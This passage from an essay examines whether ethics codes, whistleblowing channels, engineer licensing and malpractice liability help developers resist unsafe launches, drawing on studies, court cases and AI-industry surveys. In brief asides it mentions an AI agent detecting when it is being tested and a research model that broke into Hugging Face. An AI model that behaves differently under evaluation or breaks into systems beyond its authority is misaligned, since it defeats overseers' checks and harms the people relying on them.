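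ACM offers its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professionals who had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

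Everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure" in each of eleven scenarios. Seven came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on a forum, about issues such as the responsibility to report, honesty to customers and the collection of user data. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, participants said whether they would write software that evades a test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would write the software, as would 21 of the 56 who had not.

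The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario on the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, against 59 per cent of those who did not. The gap among students was nearly the same. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but the professionals' answers are also compatible with a true difference of about 30 points. The control group also got a reminder about ethics, which made an effect harder to detect. 39 of the professionals already knew that ACM had a code, so some people in the control group may have had it in mind.

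Reading a code for a few minutes also leaves out most of what might make it work. Nobody in the experiment could lose a membership or a job, had colleagues who had promised to follow the same code, or had to refuse a manager face to face. The result is good evidence that a company shouldn't expect better decisions from putting a code on its staff website, but much weaker evidence about a code that a profession teaches for years and enforces.

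Some students may have learned more from the Volkswagen scandal than from the code of ethics. None of the 19 who mentioned the scandal afterwards would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions to well-known cases could influence developers. But the researchers didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

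Earlier experiments and surveys in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined some 30 years of research in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. Having a code had no detectable effect once they allowed for other features of the workplace, but people made fewer unethical choices where the employer enforced its code. ACM investigates only a handful of complaints a year, so on this evidence its code probably has little effect by itself.

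### What stops developers who already object

A code can also fail to change what developers do because they already agree with it. Volkswagen's software engineers recognised without help from a code that the cheating software was wrong. McNamara and colleagues note that the engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

In *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people across five continents about ethical concerns from their own work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. People's own insecure circumstances or their employer's incentives often limited their attempts to resolve these concerns. Even engineers with a fairly strong position at work often could not get a problem fixed.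 The researchers conclude that engineers need collective power more than help in spotting ethical issues.

People who have had such concerns are more likely to answer a survey about them, so the study cannot show how common the concerns are. It is better evidence of what happens after someone has one, and it suggests that training people only to recognise problems is not enough. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes guide software engineers badly and that teams should discuss ethical choices as they build. For example, a team asked to keep birds off a property could compare several methods before choosing one. This works when the team is free to choose, but the tester of the medicine chatbot has already made up her mind, and her difficulty is that her manager disagrees.

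Staff at AI companies seem to know little about the channels that are supposed to help them. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described an anonymous survey of people inside the leading companies:

- 55 per cent worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
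- The vast majority had received no training on it.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- Over 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

AIWI campaigns for better policies and distributed the survey partly through its own network, so its respondents may be unusually worried. But worried staff have the most reason to look for a reporting channel, which makes their ignorance of it more troubling. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider says that managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training. If that is right, a cautious employee might avoid the training.

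The figures may already be out of date, because they predate SB 53's requirement for anonymous channels. By late 2025, Anthropic was also about to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI and Coventry University designed a newer survey for staff at six companies, with questions that only insiders could easily answer. They were still collecting responses in June 2026.

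In a more recent poll by Movchan Agency, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026). Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The headline, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, overstates the finding, because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who let a colleague's optimistic sales figure pass would count. Movchan is also a commercial agency, so the percentage deserves little weight, though the reasons people gave fit what Widder and colleagues found.

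Internal reporting channels seem to be worth having when people use them. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the study doesn't prove that the reports caused the difference.

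### How a code could help without changing anyone's mind

A code might still strengthen the tester's position with her manager. He can tell her not to worry if she only says that she feels uneasy, but he has to answer a published standard if she says that the software engineering code forbids her to approve a product without good grounds to think it safe. He may also realise how his reply would look later.

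It is less certain whether a court would protect an engineer for following the code. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had warned about its automatic train controls. In their lawsuit, IEEE told the court that an engineer's employment contract implicitly includes a duty to protect the public, but the parties settled before the court ruled.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor had refused to work on trials of a liquid medicine for children and elderly people because it contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, which would make it unlawful to dismiss someone for obeying the code. But she lost because the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid the research. In 1996 the Colorado Supreme Court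 let an accountant rely on her state licensing board's rules in a similar claim. A developer would therefore have a stronger claim citing a precise clause than a general duty to avoid harm, and a stronger one still if the clause had a state's authority. The clause on approving software is fairly precise but lacks that authority.

A company's public promise can also give staff something to cite, though it may not protect them. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues two days later. The accord did not tell staff what they needed to know, which was which conversations with an evaluator the company would allow.

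Codes could also help judges decide, after an injury, what a careful developer would have done, even if the developer never joined a professional society. The evidence that codes will be used this way for AI is mostly lawyers' predictions, such as those from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. ACM's call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning would not help a judge much, since it does not describe any test that the company should have run.

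Finally, a code may give colleagues a shared expectation, so that the tester does not refuse alone. In 1996 Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield reported a survey of graduates of two colleges. Those whose employers had a code admitted to less unethical behaviour, and the difference was larger where the employer had put real effort into the code. People may not report their own misconduct honestly, but the finding fits the later research on enforcement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its testers declined to vouch for it, which is good evidence that a shared refusal can be effective, but the testers were applying the company's own standard.

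### The US experiment with licensing software engineers

A licence would add a sanction that the codes lack. In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. ACM's council decided in May 1999 to oppose licensing. It thought licensing was premature and would do little to make software more reliable, because the field did not yet know enough about building dependable systems. Critics also objected that the general exam for engineering licences tested subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which most programmers do not use. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society on what software engineers should know, because it thought the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

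The IEEE Computer Society carried on and helped create a licensing exam in software engineering, which NCEES first offered in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. If the tester wanted an American engineering licence today, the closest option would be the computer engineering exam, which covers little of what she needs to know to check a chatbot.

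This history is weak evidence against a compulsory licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own company's products, so the software licence gave few people permission to do anything new. An exam that takes months of study and doesn't allow most candidates to do new work will attract few of them, however good it is. The exemption also means that the United States has never tested whether compulsory licences make software safer.

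Research on other occupations gives little reason for optimism about licensing. A 2015 White House report found that more than a quarter of American workers needed a licence. Most of the research it reviewed did not find that licensing improved quality or public safety, though the report warned that quality is hard to measure. Much of that research concerns work less dangerous than designing a bridge or a medical device, and a stronger effect is more plausible for the more dangerous work.

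### Three current proposals

NSPE wants a licensed engineer to certify driverless cars. Federal guidelines issued in 2016 let manufacturers certify their own automated vehicles. NSPE's *Newly Issued Federal Autonomous Vehicle Guidelines Fail to Address Major Safety Implications* asked instead for third-party certification by someone in the decision chain whose public duty "overrides competitive pressures". NSPE represents the engineers who would get this work, so it has an interest in the proposal. But the proposal would fix a weakness in the codes. If the law required a licensed engineer's seal, the chatbot's manager could not launch over the tester's refusal. He would have to find another licensed engineer, who would risk her own licence by approving the launch.

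NSPE's wording would allow the certifier to be either an employee or a third party. An employee in the decision chain knows the system well but depends on the company for her salary. A third party is harder to threaten, but she sees only what the company shows her and may want it to hire her again. Even an employee with the power to refuse certification would have been an improvement at Uber before the Tempe crash.

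The law professor Chinmayi Sharma goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposing that engineers who build commercial AI products be required to hold a licence. The profession would write technical standards for each field and discipline its own members. Sharma thinks the main problem is that engineers don't know how to build better systems or their employers tell them not to, and she wants to move control over design from companies to engineers. Her plan would fill a gap in Davis's argument for codes as it applies to AI, because a manager who dismissed an engineer for refusing dangerous work could hire only a replacement who had the same duty and could also lose their licence.

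Malpractice liability lets an injured person sue a professional, licensed or not, who falls below the standards of their own field, as in the Bolam test. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), law professor Bryan Choi examines whether this would suit people who build AI models. He thinks it suits essential work on which experts legitimately disagree. He does not consider AI essential in that way yet, so for now he favours strict liability, as Krook does for some public harms. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on what counts as careful, and malpractice rules where they do not.

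Liability would affect the tester indirectly, because the company would usually pay the damages and would want to avoid them. A manager who could ignore a professional code might listen to an insurer that asks to see the dosing tests.

### Whether AI has standards to license

ACM's 1999 objection to licensing software engineers applies with more force to large AI models. A licensing exam needs questions with agreed answers, and AI developers still have few of those. A licensed engineer also cannot certify that an agent will stay within its authority if the agent can detect when it is being tested. The engineer's seal might then do harm, because the public would take it as an assurance that nobody can yet give.

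The objection is weaker for narrow products. Nobody disputes that a dosing function should handle weights in pounds correctly, so an engineer could certify one much sooner than a general-purpose agent. Michigan SPE's *NSPE releases policy on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NSPE later proposed outcome-based standards for assessing whether an autonomous vehicle is ready, as a starting point for regulators. Such standards measure how the car performs, so they can work even if experts disagree about how to build it.

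Sharma answers that a profession would develop the standards once it existed. The history of medicine offers some support, since American states licensed doctors in the late nineteenth century, when many treatments were still useless or harmful. The same history is also a warning, because for years patients could learn little from a doctor's licence about whether the treatment would help them.

Choi's approach works best when people disagree about what good practice is. Under malpractice rules a developer can follow any of several accepted practices, and strict liability does not require a court to decide what good practice is. But under malpractice rules, companies that all test badly could cite their custom as a defence unless a court rejected it, as *Bolitho* allows.

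### Who would be shut out, and who could leave

A licence for the whole field would exclude many capable people. Some good programmers have no relevant degree, and many useful tools come from volunteers. Established engineers would probably write the entry rules, and they would earn more if fewer people got in. Large companies could pay for their staff's training more easily than start-ups could. Most Canadian provinces restrict the title "engineer" by law. Alberta changed its law in 2023 to let software engineers use the title without a licence, after technology companies complained that the restriction made it harder to recruit.

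Sharma reduces the problem by limiting the requirement to commercial products, which would spare students and most volunteers. A required sign-off would exclude even fewer people, because anyone could write the chatbot's code as long as one licensed person approved its launch. Liability wouldn't restrict who can do the work, but a small company might be unable to afford the insurance.

Developers can also work in another country. A law that licensed everyone who trains a model in California would give companies a reason to train models elsewhere. Lawmakers can mostly avoid this problem by applying the requirement to sales, as they do with medicines. If a state required a licensed engineer to approve any dosing chatbot sold to its residents, a company could not avoid the requirement by moving its developers to Singapore. Liability works similarly. A court where a child was injured can often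 hear the claim, though the family may struggle to collect from a foreign company with no local assets.

Rules on the sale of models do not cover a model that someone abroad publishes for free or one that a company uses only internally. The research model that broke into Hugging Face was not for sale, and a developer in another country could have run the same test without an American licence.
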